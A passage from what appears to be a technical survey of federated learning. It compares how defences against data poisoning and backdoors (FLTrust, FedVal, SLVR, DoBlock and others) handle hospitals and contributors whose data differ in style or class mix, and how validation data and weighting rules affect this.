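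At hospital 199, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. (The paper's text calls both groups the "worst three", but the first must be the closest.) Adding a sample of the same size from all the other hospitals left AUC at 0.842. The choice of hospitals mattered less for a neural network that reads records as a sequence. At hospital 443, that network improved slightly even with data from the three most distant hospitals.

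The score only weakly predicts the change in AUC from training on another hospital's records, though. Across pairs of hospitals, its correlation with that change was −0.30, so it explained about 9% of the variation. It still did better than comparing the hospitals' age, sex, race or mortality figures, none of which had a significant correlation. Including the outcome as well as the patients' measurements made almost no difference to the score's accuracy.

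Average performance can again improve while a subgroup does worse. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served subgroup from 58% to 83% at hospital 443, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199, even though AUC rose there. Shen's group thinks the subgroups' small size probably explains the opposite results.

The rule also depends on sources being honest. A malicious hospital with typical patients would get a good score, and the tests by Zawad and colleagues suggest that attackers are more dangerous when their data resemble everyone else's.

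### Accuracy on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Researchers usually study feature shift in federated learning using image datasets. The most common, PACS, has seven classes, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each contributor normally holds images in one style, so the experiment resembles hospitals that use different cameras more than hospitals that treat different patients.

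Two papers from 2026 report accuracy for each style. Wang, Shen and colleagues used ten contributors in *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration*. Their method separates features that work across styles from features tied to one style, then retrains the tied features to help identify the class instead of discarding them. Wu, Ji and colleagues used twenty contributors in *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew*. Their method groups similar contributors and trains a separate feature extractor for each group, and the server trains one classifier on the combined features.

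The table gives accuracy in per cent. It includes two older methods that both papers tested. The method by Chen, Huang and Ye keeps only the more important parameter changes, and FDSE tries to remove style information inside each layer.

| Study and method | Photo | Painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: plain averaging | 61.0 | 52.5 | 74.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
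| Wang and colleagues: Chen's method | 70.4 | 65.8 | 80.6 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| Wang and colleagues: FDSE | 69.3 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 |
| Wang and colleagues: new method | 75.2 | 68.7 | 79.9 | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| Wu and colleagues: plain averaging | 64.4 | 49.9 | 69.4 | 50.6 | 58.5 |
| Wu and colleagues: Chen's method | 65.2 | 44.2 | 55.7 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Wu and colleagues: FDSE | 67.6 | 51.5 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 71.1 |
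| Wu and colleagues: new method | 69.5 | 45.8 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

Under plain averaging, accuracy differed between styles by 25 points in one study and 20 in the other. Paintings were the hardest style in both. Sketches were the easiest in Wang's experiment but almost as hard as paintings in Wu's. Wu's group shrank all pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, which may blur thin lines. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, used 224 × 224 pictures and a larger network, and plain averaging reached 89.4% on sketches.

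But FDSE reached 84.9% on the small pictures, so they still contained enough information. Wu and colleagues also found that replacing the final classifier while keeping the same feature extractors raised accuracy on sketches from 45.2% to 79.6%. The joint model's features could already distinguish the sketches, but the classifier trained by averaging used them poorly.

A method can raise mean accuracy without helping the style it serves worst. Wu's method raised mean accuracy by 8.5 points over plain averaging but lowered accuracy on paintings by 4.0 points. Wang's method improved every style and helped paintings the most. Rankings also change between studies. Chen's method was 7 points better than plain averaging in Wang's experiment but 5.5 points worse in Wu's. Neither comparison includes a model trained on the pooled pictures, so the results do not show how much of the gap between styles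 comes from federated training and how much from some styles being harder.

Najafi, Tavassolipour and Shariatpanahi (2026), in *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew*, obtained smaller gains on PACS, of up to 2.6 points over plain averaging. Their clustering results matter more for security. Contributors first trained briefly from the same starting parameters, and the server sorted their updates into four clusters without knowing any contributor's style. They compared these clusters with the true styles using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. With 40 contributors, the index was between 0.61 and 0.70 after one pass through the local data and reached 0.99 after five.

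Honest updates therefore clearly reflect the contributor's style. A defence that groups similar updates and rejects the smaller groups might reject honest updates in a rare style instead of an attacker's.

### Backdoors when contributors' styles differ

Few studies have varied style and poisoned the data in the same experiment. In their 2023 benchmark, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on PACS and similar datasets, but ran their attacks on datasets divided by class. In *DoBlock* (2026), Tan, Li and colleagues describe their defence as the first designed for backdoors under feature shift.

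Tan's group used Digits, a collection of handwritten digits (MNIST), scanned postal digits (USPS), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and computer-generated digits (SYN). Under plain averaging, with no defense, the differences in style did not protect the model. The backdoor worked on 99.4% of the triggered digits, and average clean accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.1% without an attack. On PACS, attack success was 100%.

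Most existing defences did not protect it either. The group tested twelve on Digits, and seven left average attack success above 95%, including MultiKrum (a variant of Krum), the geometric median and FLAME. A defence that prunes the network had the lowest attack success, 32%, but its average clean accuracy was only 54%. FLTrust, one of the seven, had 100% attack success and 12% clean accuracy. A model that assigned nearly every image to the attacker's class would produce both figures, so this looks more like a collapsed model than a working backdoor.

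Some defences protected users of one source much better than users of another. Under a defence called MMA, the attack succeeded on 3% of MNIST digits, 25% of postal digits, 54% of computer-generated digits and 52% of house numbers. Clean accuracy on the house numbers was 82%, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain the 52%. An average over sources would hide these differences, as an average over contributors did in the experiments by Lai and colleagues.

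These results alone do not show that the differences in style caused the failures, because every test on Digits included all four sources. The 2023 benchmark allows a rough comparison, since it also included attacks on models trained on MNIST alone, with moderate label skew (α = 0.5). The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Defence | MNIST alone (Huang and colleagues) | Four digit sources (Tan and colleagues) |
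|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| FoolsGold | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| CRFL (clips the model and adds noise) | 33.9 | 99.2 |
| DnC (removes outliers) | 10.4 | 98.5 |

The geometric median and FoolsGold had already failed with a single source, so style cannot be the main reason for their failure. Style is a more plausible reason for DnC's failure, because DnC had stopped the backdoor on MNIST and on the postal digits alone, where attack success was 9.6% (a model with no backdoor can score about 10%). DnC detects updates that stand out along the direction in which updates differ most. With four sources, that direction may reflect style more than the attack. This explanation is an inference, and the two studies also differ in their networks and other settings.

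The benchmark's tests of Byzantine attacks include one other kind of source difference. Two defences, FLTrust and Sageflow, used photographed house numbers as the server's reference set, while the contributors held handwritten digits. When a fifth of the contributors mislabelled part of their data, accuracy was 11% with FLTrust and 99% with Sageflow. FLTrust failed completely, but Sageflow's result shows that a mismatched reference set does not always cause failure.

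DoBlock, the defence proposed by Tan and colleagues, lowered attack success on Digits to 0.7% and raised average clean accuracy to 90.2%. Contributors jointly train only a small module that adjusts the style of a picture. Each contributor trains a private classifier on its own data, so an attacker's false labels never enter anyone else's classifier directly. The higher clean accuracy partly reflects a comparison of personal models with a single joint one. A hospital that had never seen a certain condition would gain little from DoBlock, because the other hospitals would not share the classifiers they had trained to recognise it.

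### Defences for unusual honest contributors

Several defences from 2024 were designed for contributors with different data, but the available evidence on them comes from label skew. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, examine which parameters matter for each contributor's data instead of how far its update lies from the others. The importance of parameter v on a dataset D is the average of

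(∂ log p(y | x, w) / ∂w_v)²

over the examples in D, where p(y | x, w) is the probability that the model with parameters w gives to the correct label. The value is large if a small change in the parameter would greatly change the model's prediction. The defence computes this importance on the contributor's data and again on a clean reference set, and takes the difference.

During local training, it penalizes changes to parameters whose importance differs greatly between the two datasets. During aggregation, the server gives less weight to contributors whose total difference is large. With 30% of contributors malicious, the penalty alone held attack success to about 12% on MNIST and 30% on CIFAR-10.

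However, this defence does little to help the specialist hospital. The paper notes that unusual honest data and poisoned data both produce large differences, so the specialist would lose influence along with the attacker. If the reference images all came from one kind of camera, the defence might also penalise every hospital that uses another kind. Contributors must also apply the penalty during their own training, which a Byzantine contributor could refuse to do.

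In two other papers, Huang's group tries to avoid needing a matching reference set. *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) clusters contributors by the importance of their parameters, based on the observation that triggered data and unusual honest data produce different patterns. *Self-Driven Entropy Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) uses an arbitrary public dataset and relies on honest models being more confident in their predictions. If a difference in camera or drawing style changed either signal, these defences could make the same mistake as the older ones. The tests by Tan's group on Digits included none of the three methods, so they do not show whether this happens.

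### Source markers and triggers

A hospital's image artefacts and a backdoor trigger are both easy for a model to detect, and both can occur together with a particular label in the training data. A natural source marker could therefore plausibly act like a trigger, but this is an inference from separate experiments.

Suppose the malicious hospital labels its melanomas as moles, and its camera gives every photograph a slight tint. A model might learn to classify melanomas as moles only when the tint is present. It would then miss melanomas in patients photographed with similar cameras, while its accuracy on other photographs would hardly change.

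The nearest experimental evidence comes from a test in which Tan and colleagues separated the two parts of a backdoor attack.

| What the attacker changed | Digits: clean accuracy | Digits: attack success | PACS: clean accuracy | PACS: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1 | 0.9 | 86.4 | 2.7 |
| Trigger only | 80.7 | 1.4 | 83.6 | 3.8 |
| Labels only | 76.0 | 10.2 | 74.7 | 22.0 |
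| Trigger and labels | 82.0 | 99.4 | 85.8 | 100.0 |

Tan's group suggests that, when the attacker changed only the labels, the model treated some natural features of the data as implicit triggers, which would explain why attack success rose without a trigger in the training data. But false labels can also make a model choose the attacker's class more often for all kinds of pictures, and the fall in clean accuracy fits this simpler explanation. A better test would compare errors on pictures in the attacker's style with errors on pictures in other styles.

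A contributor might be able to harm the model without using false labels. In the X-ray example, all of B's labels were correct, yet its data led the model to miss every case of oedema there. A malicious hospital could presumably create a similar correlation by withholding some of its positive cases. This would be a form of the attack analysed by Mahloujifar and colleagues, in which the attacker submits only genuine examples. Balancing by disease rate might reduce the harm, but a server that cannot see the data would have to rely on each hospital's own case count.

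### Adversarial inputs that transfer between contributors

Another attack uses adversarial inputs, which are examples altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Unlike backdoors, they exploit mistakes the model already makes, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the training data or updates.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which one contributor creates adversarial inputs with its local model and uses them against another contributor's model. The attacker may have trained honestly throughout and may already have left the federation. Robust aggregation would not protect against this, because there may be no malicious update to reject.

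Their theorem gives an upper limit on the difference between the attacker's and the victim's loss on the same altered input. One term of the limit grows with the difference between the attacker's and the victim's class mixes, and another depends on the training process. (As printed, the first term sums the signed differences over all classes, which always gives zero. It should presumably use absolute differences.) If the limit is small, an input that fools the attacker's model should also raise the victim's loss. A large limit does not mean that the victim is safe, since the actual difference may be much smaller.

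Resemblance to the attacker therefore appears to increase the risk here, as it did for the backdoors Lai and colleagues studied. But the theorem covers only resemblance in class mix. Its derivation assumes that examples of a class are alike across contributors, so it cannot show whether a different camera or drawing style would make an adversarial input less likely to transfer.

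## Tests of validation data: who holds it and how much each contributor supplies

Validation data can help a server tell an honest specialist from a malicious hospital that sends the same updates. In the earlier one-parameter example, a trusted sample of the patients the model will serve would show whether to take the specialist's patients into account (x = 1) or not (x = 0). But a sample collected only at the nine ordinary hospitals would point to x = 0 whether the other hospital was an honest specialist or malicious. The value of validation data therefore depends on where it comes from. It also depends on who holds it.

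### A reference set at the server

In the defence proposed in *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects and labels a small reference set, usually of 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as a contributor would. This gives the server an update of its own, g₀. The trust score of contributor i, whose update is g_i, is

TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An update that points away from the server's gets no weight. The server rescales all updates to the length of g₀ so that nobody gains influence by sending a larger one. It then averages them, using the trust scores as weights.

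Suppose the model has two parameters, the reference set resembles the ordinary hospitals' photographs, and g₀ = (1, 0). The eight ordinary hospitals also send (1, 0) and score 1. The malicious hospital scores 0 if it sends (−19, 0) but 0.96 if it sends (0.96, 0.28). The honest specialist sends (3, 4) because its data require a large change in the second parameter. It scores 0.6, and rescaling shrinks its update to (0.6, 0.8). If the malicious hospital sends (0.96, 0.28), it has 10.0% of the total weight and the specialist has 6.3%. A specialist that sent (0, 5) would have no weight.

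The defence requires an honest server and a reference set free of poison, an assumption that Nguyen and colleagues call unrealistic in many defences for graph data. But it doesn't need an honest majority, and its final error has a proven limit for any number of malicious contributors. The proof assumes that the reference set and every contributor's data come from one distribution, so it doesn't cover the specialist.

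The experiments do cover label skew. In the main image tests, about half of each contributor's images came from a single class, and 20 of the 100 contributors were malicious. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, FLTrust had an error rate of 18%, compared with 16% for plain averaging, 24% for the trimmed mean and 54% for Krum. An attack designed for FLTrust raised its error rate only to 20%. A backdoor attack that relied on enlarged updates succeeded 2% of the time against FLTrust, compared with 96% against the trimmed mean and 100% against plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust withstood the attack designed for it with up to 60% of contributors malicious. This is consistent with the breakdown point of one half, which applies to servers that have only the updates.

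The server's reference set was too small to replace the contributors. A model trained only on its 100 examples misclassified 21% of handwritten digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust, which also used the contributors' updates.

### Unrepresentative reference sets

The same paper tested reference sets with too many examples of one class. Each set had 100 examples in total, with the rest split among the other nine classes. The table gives error rates (%) without an attack and under the attack designed for FLTrust.

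| Share from one class | Examples of each other class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| 40% | about 7 | 18 | 27 | 12 | 16 |
| 60% | about 4 | 21 | 68 | 15 | 90 |
| 80% | about 2 | 90 | 90 | 16 | 90 |
| 100% | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With ten equally common classes, a model that gives the same answer for every image has an error rate of 90%. FLTrust tolerated moderate imbalance, but as the imbalance grew, it stopped protecting against attacks before it lost its accuracy in normal operation. On the clothing pictures with a 60% share, the error without an attack was still only 15%, so a server that tested the defence in normal operation would have had little warning that an attack could ruin the model.

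*XFED* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another dataset, Purchase, with 20% of contributors malicious. As the share of one class in the reference set rose from 10% to 90%, the paper's measure of attack impact rose from 8.8 to 17.1. Its other FLTrust experiments use the 10% share, where the defence works best.

Protection against the backdoor was less sensitive to imbalance. Across the six datasets in the original paper, the backdoor's success rate never exceeded 6% when one class made up 80% or less of the reference set. Rescaling probably explains this, because it removes the advantage of enlarged updates whatever the reference set contains.

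These tests varied the mix of classes but not the style of the examples. Gong, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *AGRAMPLIFIER*, warn more generally that FLTrust may become less effective if the clean set differs from the original distribution. FLTrust's earlier failures on digits from different sources suggest that differences in style can also be serious. But those tests included an attack, so they do not show how much of the damage came from penalising honest contributors.

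### Scoring each class separately

A server can also test each contributor's model on its reference set instead of comparing directions. An average loss would favour contributors that do well on common classes, so Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, score each class separately. The score of contributor d is

S_d = Σ_k [ max(1, (L̄_k / L̄)^s₂) · s₁ · (L̄_k − L_{k,d}) / MAD_k + C · s₁ ]

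Here L_{k,d} is the loss of the contributor's model on reference examples of class k, L̄_k is its average over all contributors, L̄ is the average loss over all classes, and MAD_k measures the spread. The constants s₁ and C are both 3. In each round, the server tries several values of s₂ and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the reference set. It then averages the updates, weighted by the scores.

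With ten classes, a contributor with average losses scores 90. (This example omits a similar term for overall loss that the published implementation adds.) Suppose melanoma has twice the average loss and s₂ is 3, so its multiplier is 2³ = 8. If the specialist's model is one unit of spread better than average on melanoma and average on everything else, it gains 24 points and scores 114. The same advantage on an easy condition would add only 3 points. FedVal can therefore raise the specialist's weight where FLTrust would lower it, provided the reference set contains enough melanomas.

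Valadi's group tested this on FEMNIST, with 3,597 writers as contributors and a reference set balanced across classes. Each digit had about four times as many training examples as each letter. Accuracy on lowercase letters was 32% under plain averaging and 53% under FedVal, and the two methods had similar accuracy on the more common classes. In a test on CIFAR-10, 70% of the contributors had no examples of two of the ten classes. Most methods, including plain averaging, had near-zero accuracy on those two classes, but FedVal learned them.

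The reference set could be very small. One example per class was enough to resist an attack on overall accuracy, and 75 examples, an average of 7.5 per class, were enough against contributors that labelled horses as deer. The second attack affected every horse, so ordinary images of horses in the reference set could reveal it. But a model that misclassifies only lesions beside a coloured sticker would have a normal loss in every class on ordinary photographs, however many the server tested.

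For the same reason, the server can't detect damage to a group that is missing from the reference set. If the set contains no photographs taken through a magnifying lens, an update that ruins the model on such photographs can still get a high score. The server can extend the score to any group for which it has examples. Valadi and colleagues did this with income records and raised recall, the share of actual positives that a model finds, from 19% to 50% for under-represented groups. But the server has to know in advance which groups to include.

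Another weakness of the score is that it compares each contributor with the average. A malicious contributor could send a very bad model to raise the average loss and make its partners' models look better. Valadi and colleagues consider this mostly irrelevant to classification because the loss is limited, but cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit unless the server imposes one.

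### Private validation sets and a trusted trainer

Contributors may have better validation data than the server, especially for unusual patients. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019) studied joint training by up to about twenty organisations, such as banks or hospitals, in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*. Each organisation sends a training set and a private validation set to a central server, which pools the training data. Secure hardware can keep the data encrypted outside the protected part of the processor and let the organisations check which program is running. The organisations must trust the hardware and the program, but they don't have to show one another their records.

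The server trains a joint model on all the training data and a local model on each organisation's own. It then compares the two on that organisation's validation set. Organisation i receives the joint model only if

error of the joint model on V_i < error of local model i on V_i

where V_i is its validation set. Otherwise it receives its local model. The rule protects an organisation from a joint model that is worse for it overall, but the local model is a weak standard of comparison. If there are ten organisations, the joint model has about ten times as much training data and can carry a good deal of poison before it becomes the worse of the two.

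Hayes and Ohrimenko tested what they call contamination attacks, in which a contributor's altered records create a false association between an attribute and a label. They divided three datasets at random among ten parties, one of them malicious. The table shows the percentage of validation records with the chosen attribute that the joint model assigned to the attacker's label.

| Records | False association | No contamination | 5% of training records contaminated |
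|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Race and low education | 0 | 22 |
| Credit records | Single men and default | 11 | 23 |
| Newsgroup posts | "Computer" and baseball | 0 | 37 |
| Newsgroup posts | "BMW" and baseball | 0 | 38 |

In all four cases the joint model was still more accurate overall than a local model, so the server would have released it to everyone. If a tenth of the validation records had the attribute and the model gave 22% of them the false label, overall error would rise by at most 2.2 points, which the gain from the extra training data can easily hide.

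Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried finer checks. Precision on the attacker's label fell visibly when a tenth of the training records were contaminated, but the drop was less visible at lower levels. They also left one party out of training and tested the resulting model on that party's data, which worked no better. When 1% to 8% of the training set was contaminated, accuracy on the attacker's data was almost the same as on an honest party's. This test would also make the honest specialist look suspicious, because a model trained without its data would probably do poorly on its patients.

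A change to training did work. A second model was trained to predict which party a record came from, using only the joint model's prediction, and the joint model was trained to make this difficult. This brought the false association in the personal records close to its level in a local model. In theory, however, the method removes every pattern specific to one party, which could include the specialist's real knowledge of rare conditions.

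In the only test where the parties' data differed, Hayes and Ohrimenko divided the personal records among nine parties by occupation, and the defence lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 70.9%. The test included no contaminated records, so it does not show whether the defence still stops an attack when honest parties' data differ.

The experiments also used one large validation set for all parties because the datasets were small. Measurements on private validation sets would be much noisier. If 20 of the 200 records in a party's private set had the attribute, a contaminated model that mislabels 22% of such records would mislabel about four.

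### Contributors who check one another

In federated learning, contributors can test each other's updates on their own data without sharing those data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, proposed a version in which the server averages small random groups of updates and sends each averaged model to several contributors for testing. When contributors' data differ, they first tell the server which classes they have many examples of, and each tests only those classes. A hospital with no melanoma data would therefore not test models on melanoma.

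Each validator reports only whether the model passes on each class, so nobody can inflate a score with an enormous number. If r of the e validators report a problem and r is at least 1, the averaged model's weight is

c = max(0, v · [1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²])

with v = 0.5. (The published formula has no exception for r = 0, where it would penalise a model that nobody had reported.) With three validators, one report halves the weight and two reduce it to zero.

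The arrangement requires an honest server and enough honest contributors with data from each class. It also reveals information about small groups of updates, so Zhao's group adds noise to the averaged models before sending them out. In an experiment with ten averaged models, one poisoned, halving the poisoned model's weight reduced the attacker's success to about 15%, and a second report reduced it to 10%. The experiments used both an even division of the data and a skewed one with at most two classes per contributor, but the discussion of these figures doesn't distinguish between the two. Zhao's group also left out triggers added to images.

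Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, avoid showing anybody's model to other contributors. Each contributor splits its update and a few validation examples into random shares and sends them to several computing nodes. The nodes can jointly calculate a model's accuracy without any one of them seeing the model or the examples. For contributor i's model w_i and validator j's examples V_j, the score is

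s_ij = accuracy(w_i, V_j) − accuracy(w, V_j)

where w is the previous joint model. If the server allows for m_c malicious contributors among m, it picks 2m_c + 1 random validators for each update, so honest validators are always in the majority. The nodes discard the m_c/2 highest and m_c/2 lowest scores, average the rest, and keep the fraction 1 − m_c/m of updates with the best averages. They also reject unusually large updates. Most of the nodes must be honest, and the server needs a good estimate of m_c.

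The main experiments had 100 contributors, ten of them malicious, with moderate label skew (α = 0.5). When each defence faced an attack adapted to it, SLVR reached 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while four simpler checks on the size or direction of updates reached 12.2% to 29.1%. Against attacks not adapted to the defence, the accuracies of all five methods were within about three percentage points of one another.

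Choi's group also tested whether a defence could accept honest contributors with a new style of data. Training began with 100 contributors who held handwritten digits, and some later switched to photographed house numbers. Two checks with limits based on a fixed set of handwritten digits rejected every update from the house-number contributors because those updates were much larger. SLVR accepted enough of them for the model to learn both styles, but Choi's group had switched off SLVR's check on update size for this test. A similar check based on the median size also struggled with the change. The version of SLVR that adapted to the new contributors therefore lacked part of the defence that withstood the attacks.

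The specialist hospital could have trouble with SLVR even without an attacker. If m_c/m is a tenth, the nodes drop the lowest-scoring tenth of updates in every round. A model trained mainly on melanoma may do poorly on other hospitals' photographs, so the specialist hospital's update could be the one dropped each time.

Checking accuracy is slow. For twenty contributors with ten validation examples each and a model of 11 million parameters, it took about seven minutes on a simulated local network and 58 minutes on a slower one. Much of this work can run in parallel, but it recurs in every round.

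### Dividing the examples between sources

Someone has to decide how many validation examples each source supplies, whoever holds the data. Suppose 5% of all photographs are taken through a magnifying lens, and the server tests the finished model on 1,000 photographs in the same proportions. If accuracy on the lens photographs falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, which the server could easily attribute to chance.

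For an accuracy of p measured on n independent examples, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 5.7 points for 50 examples and 1.8 points for 500. The table compares three ways to divide the 1,000 photographs. The last column shows the error in overall accuracy after the server weights the two styles by their real shares, 95% and 5%.

| Division | Ordinary photographs | Lens photographs | Error, ordinary (points) | Error, lens (points) | Error, overall (points) |
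|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 950 | 50 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| At least 200 of each | 800 | 200 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Even with the proportional set, the server could detect a 40-point fall if it measured accuracy on the lens photographs separately, because the fall is seven times the standard error. For large failures, reporting each source's accuracy separately therefore matters more than collecting more examples. How the validation set is divided among sources matters for smaller failures, because a fall from 80% to 75% is less than one standard error with 50 examples but nearly three with 500.

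Equal division gives the most precise figure for the rare style, but a minimum of 200 provides much of the same benefit and hardly affects the overall figure. Both need reweighting. Without it, the equal set would show a fall of 20 points instead of 2, which exaggerates the effect on a typical patient.

Dividing the validation data into many groups soon leaves too few examples in each. If ten hospitals each supply 100 photographs spread evenly over ten conditions, each combination of hospital and condition has only ten photographs, and the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 100 combinations to check, some will look bad by chance. Ten photographs of the same patient would be even less informative, because the standard error formula assumes independent examples.

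None of the studies in this section varied each contributor's share of a fixed number of validation examples. Valadi and colleagues varied the total number, Choi and colleagues took the same number from everyone, and Hayes and Ohrimenko used a common set. The closest evidence comes from the FLTrust experiment, which varied the class mix of 100 reference examples. Its results are consistent with a minimum, because the defence still worked under moderate imbalance but failed on several datasets when one class dominated and the others had only two to four examples each. The experiment varied classes rather than contributors, however, so the case for a minimum per contributor rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

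The calculation also leaves out the training data that contributors lose by supplying validation examples. A hospital with 600 photographs loses a twelfth of its training data if it sets aside 50 and five-sixths if it sets aside 500. In one FLTrust experiment on medical images, the server's reference set was as large as the entire training set of one of the 40 contributors, about 100 images. Hospitals with the most unusual data may be harmed most by giving up examples.

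One remedy is five-fold cross-validation, which uses each photograph once for validation and four times for training, but the server must then train the joint model five times. Zhao's and Choi's methods instead have validators reuse examples from their own training data. This is reasonable for comparing other contributors' updates but less suitable for judging the finished model, which has already learned from those photographs and will probably do better on them than on photographs of new patients.

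### Validators who lie

Under Hayes and Ohrimenko's release rule, a false validation set does little harm to other contributors, because it affects only which model its owner receives. When contributors judge each other's updates, one who lies can get a poisoned update accepted or a clean one rejected.

Zhao and colleagues considered 100 contributors, ten of them malicious, with three validators for each average of ten updates. They estimated a probability of 0.0003 that an averaged model contains one poisoned update and goes only to malicious validators. False complaints are a bigger problem, because by the same counting method an average of ten honest updates has a 30% chance of going to at least one malicious validator, whose complaint would be enough to halve its weight. The risk is greater still for rare classes. If only six eligible validators hold a class and two of them are malicious,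 both will be among the three chosen in a fifth of cases, and together they can reduce an honest model's weight to zero.

SLVR's larger panels reduce the effect of false scores. In a test by Choi's group, malicious validators gave every malicious update the best possible score and every honest one the worst. With ten malicious contributors among 100, each panel has 21 validators, and the nodes discard the five highest and five lowest scores. A random panel includes more than five malicious validators only about 0.5% of the time. With twenty malicious contributors, each panel has 41 validators and the nodes discard ten scores at each end, but a random panel includes more than ten malicious validators about 12% of the time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 72% in that test. However, the attackers sent only updates that were at least as accurate on their own data as a typical honest model. Attackers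 who relied more on their lying validators might have done more damage.

How a server divides validation examples among contributors also determines how much influence a dishonest contributor has. If each contributor's share is proportional to the size of its dataset, a contributor can gain influence by claiming to have more data. An attacker can instead register several fake contributors if every contributor supplies the same number of examples. Even one malicious hospital that supplies a tenth of the examples could reduce a reported accuracy of 80% to 72% by labelling all of them wrongly, which is four times the effect of the real failure on lens photographs.

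Discarding extreme reports limits such lies, but it can also discard a true report from the specialist. Suppose a new joint model leaves accuracy unchanged at nine hospitals, while the specialist reports that accuracy on its patients has fallen by 40 points. A trimmed mean or a median of the ten reports is zero. A malicious hospital could send the same report to block a good model, so the server cannot tell an honest report from a false one, just as it could not with updates. To do so, it needs examples from the specialist with labels it can check. If the report is true, 50 such photographs would be enough to confirm it.

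## Studies of how much weight to give each contributor's training data

A server with trustworthy examples can decide how much each contributor's data should count, as well as whether to accept it at all. Federated averaging bases this weight only on the size of the dataset. For example, a hospital with many photographs gets a large weight even if its patients differ from those the model will serve.

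### Balancing distance against size

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, set the weights by comparing each source with a small reference set. Their measure of difference, the discrepancy, depends on the kind of model that the server wants to train:

d_i = max over all models h of | loss of h on source i − loss of h on the reference set |

The discrepancy is large if some model does well on one dataset and badly on the other. If every available model does about equally well on both, the source can substitute for the reference set even if its photographs look different. For yes-or-no classification, the server can estimate the discrepancy d_i by reversing all the labels in one dataset and training a classifier on the two together in the ordinary way. A classifier that fits the combined data is right on one original dataset and wrong on the other, so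 a good fit means a large discrepancy.

The server then chooses weights q_i (the paper writes α_i) that are not negative, add up to one and minimise

Σ q_i · d_i + λ · √(Σ q_i² / m_i)

where m_i is the number of examples from source i. The first term is the average discrepancy. The second measures sampling error, which grows when training relies on few examples. Konstantinov and Lampert derived this objective from an upper bound on the trained model's error on the target distribution. They leave λ adjustable and choose it by cross-validation on the reference set, which can itself be one of the sources.

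Suppose the server has 100 reference photographs, with a discrepancy of 0. Hospital B has 400 photographs and a discrepancy of 0.05, and hospital C has 2,000 and a discrepancy of 0.2. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the weight of a source with m_i photographs and discrepancy d_i is proportional to m_i · (ν − d_i), or zero if d_i exceeds ν. The cutoff ν rises with λ. At λ = 1 it is 0.08, so the server's and B's weights are in the ratio 100 × 0.08 to 400 × 0.03, or 8 to 12, and C's weight is zero.

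| λ | Reference set | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| Very large | 4% | 16% | 80% |

The last row gives the weights used in federated averaging. At λ = 5, C has slightly more weight than B, but each of B's photographs counts more than four times as much as each of C's. A rule that either adds or leaves out whole datasets would have to use all of C's photographs at full weight or none of them.

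The weights reflect how useful a source is for the target patients, not how honest it is. Hospital B's discrepancy could come from a slightly different camera. It could also come from 20 false labels among its 400 photographs, because changing 5% of the labels changes any model's error rate by at most five percentage points. At λ = 1, B gets 60% of the weight in either case. If the 20 photographs carried a trigger, they would make up 3% of the weighted training data, and the objective would penalize them no more than a harmless difference. Conversely, if the reference photographs come from ordinary hospitals, an honest specialist will have a large discrepancy and get little weight.

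The size of the model also affects this comparison. A large neural network can memorise its training examples, so some setting of its weights would be right on every reference photograph and wrong on nearly every photograph from any given hospital. Every hospital's estimated discrepancy would then be close to 1, and the estimates could not be used to tell the hospitals apart. Konstantinov and Lampert avoided this problem by using linear models on 25 or 100 features.

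### Tests on reviews and animal pictures

The first experiments trained models to decide whether Amazon customer reviews were positive, using reviews of 957 products. Each product served in turn as the target, with 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews from every other product as outside data. The average error was 30.1% when training on the reference set alone, 31.2% when training on all the data, and 28.9% with the weighted method. Taking a median of separately trained models was worse than all three, with errors of 32.5% to 32.9%. A much simpler method, rescaling each product's features to the same mean and spread before pooling, had an error of 29.8%, so most of the weighted method's improvement over pooling was possible without weights.

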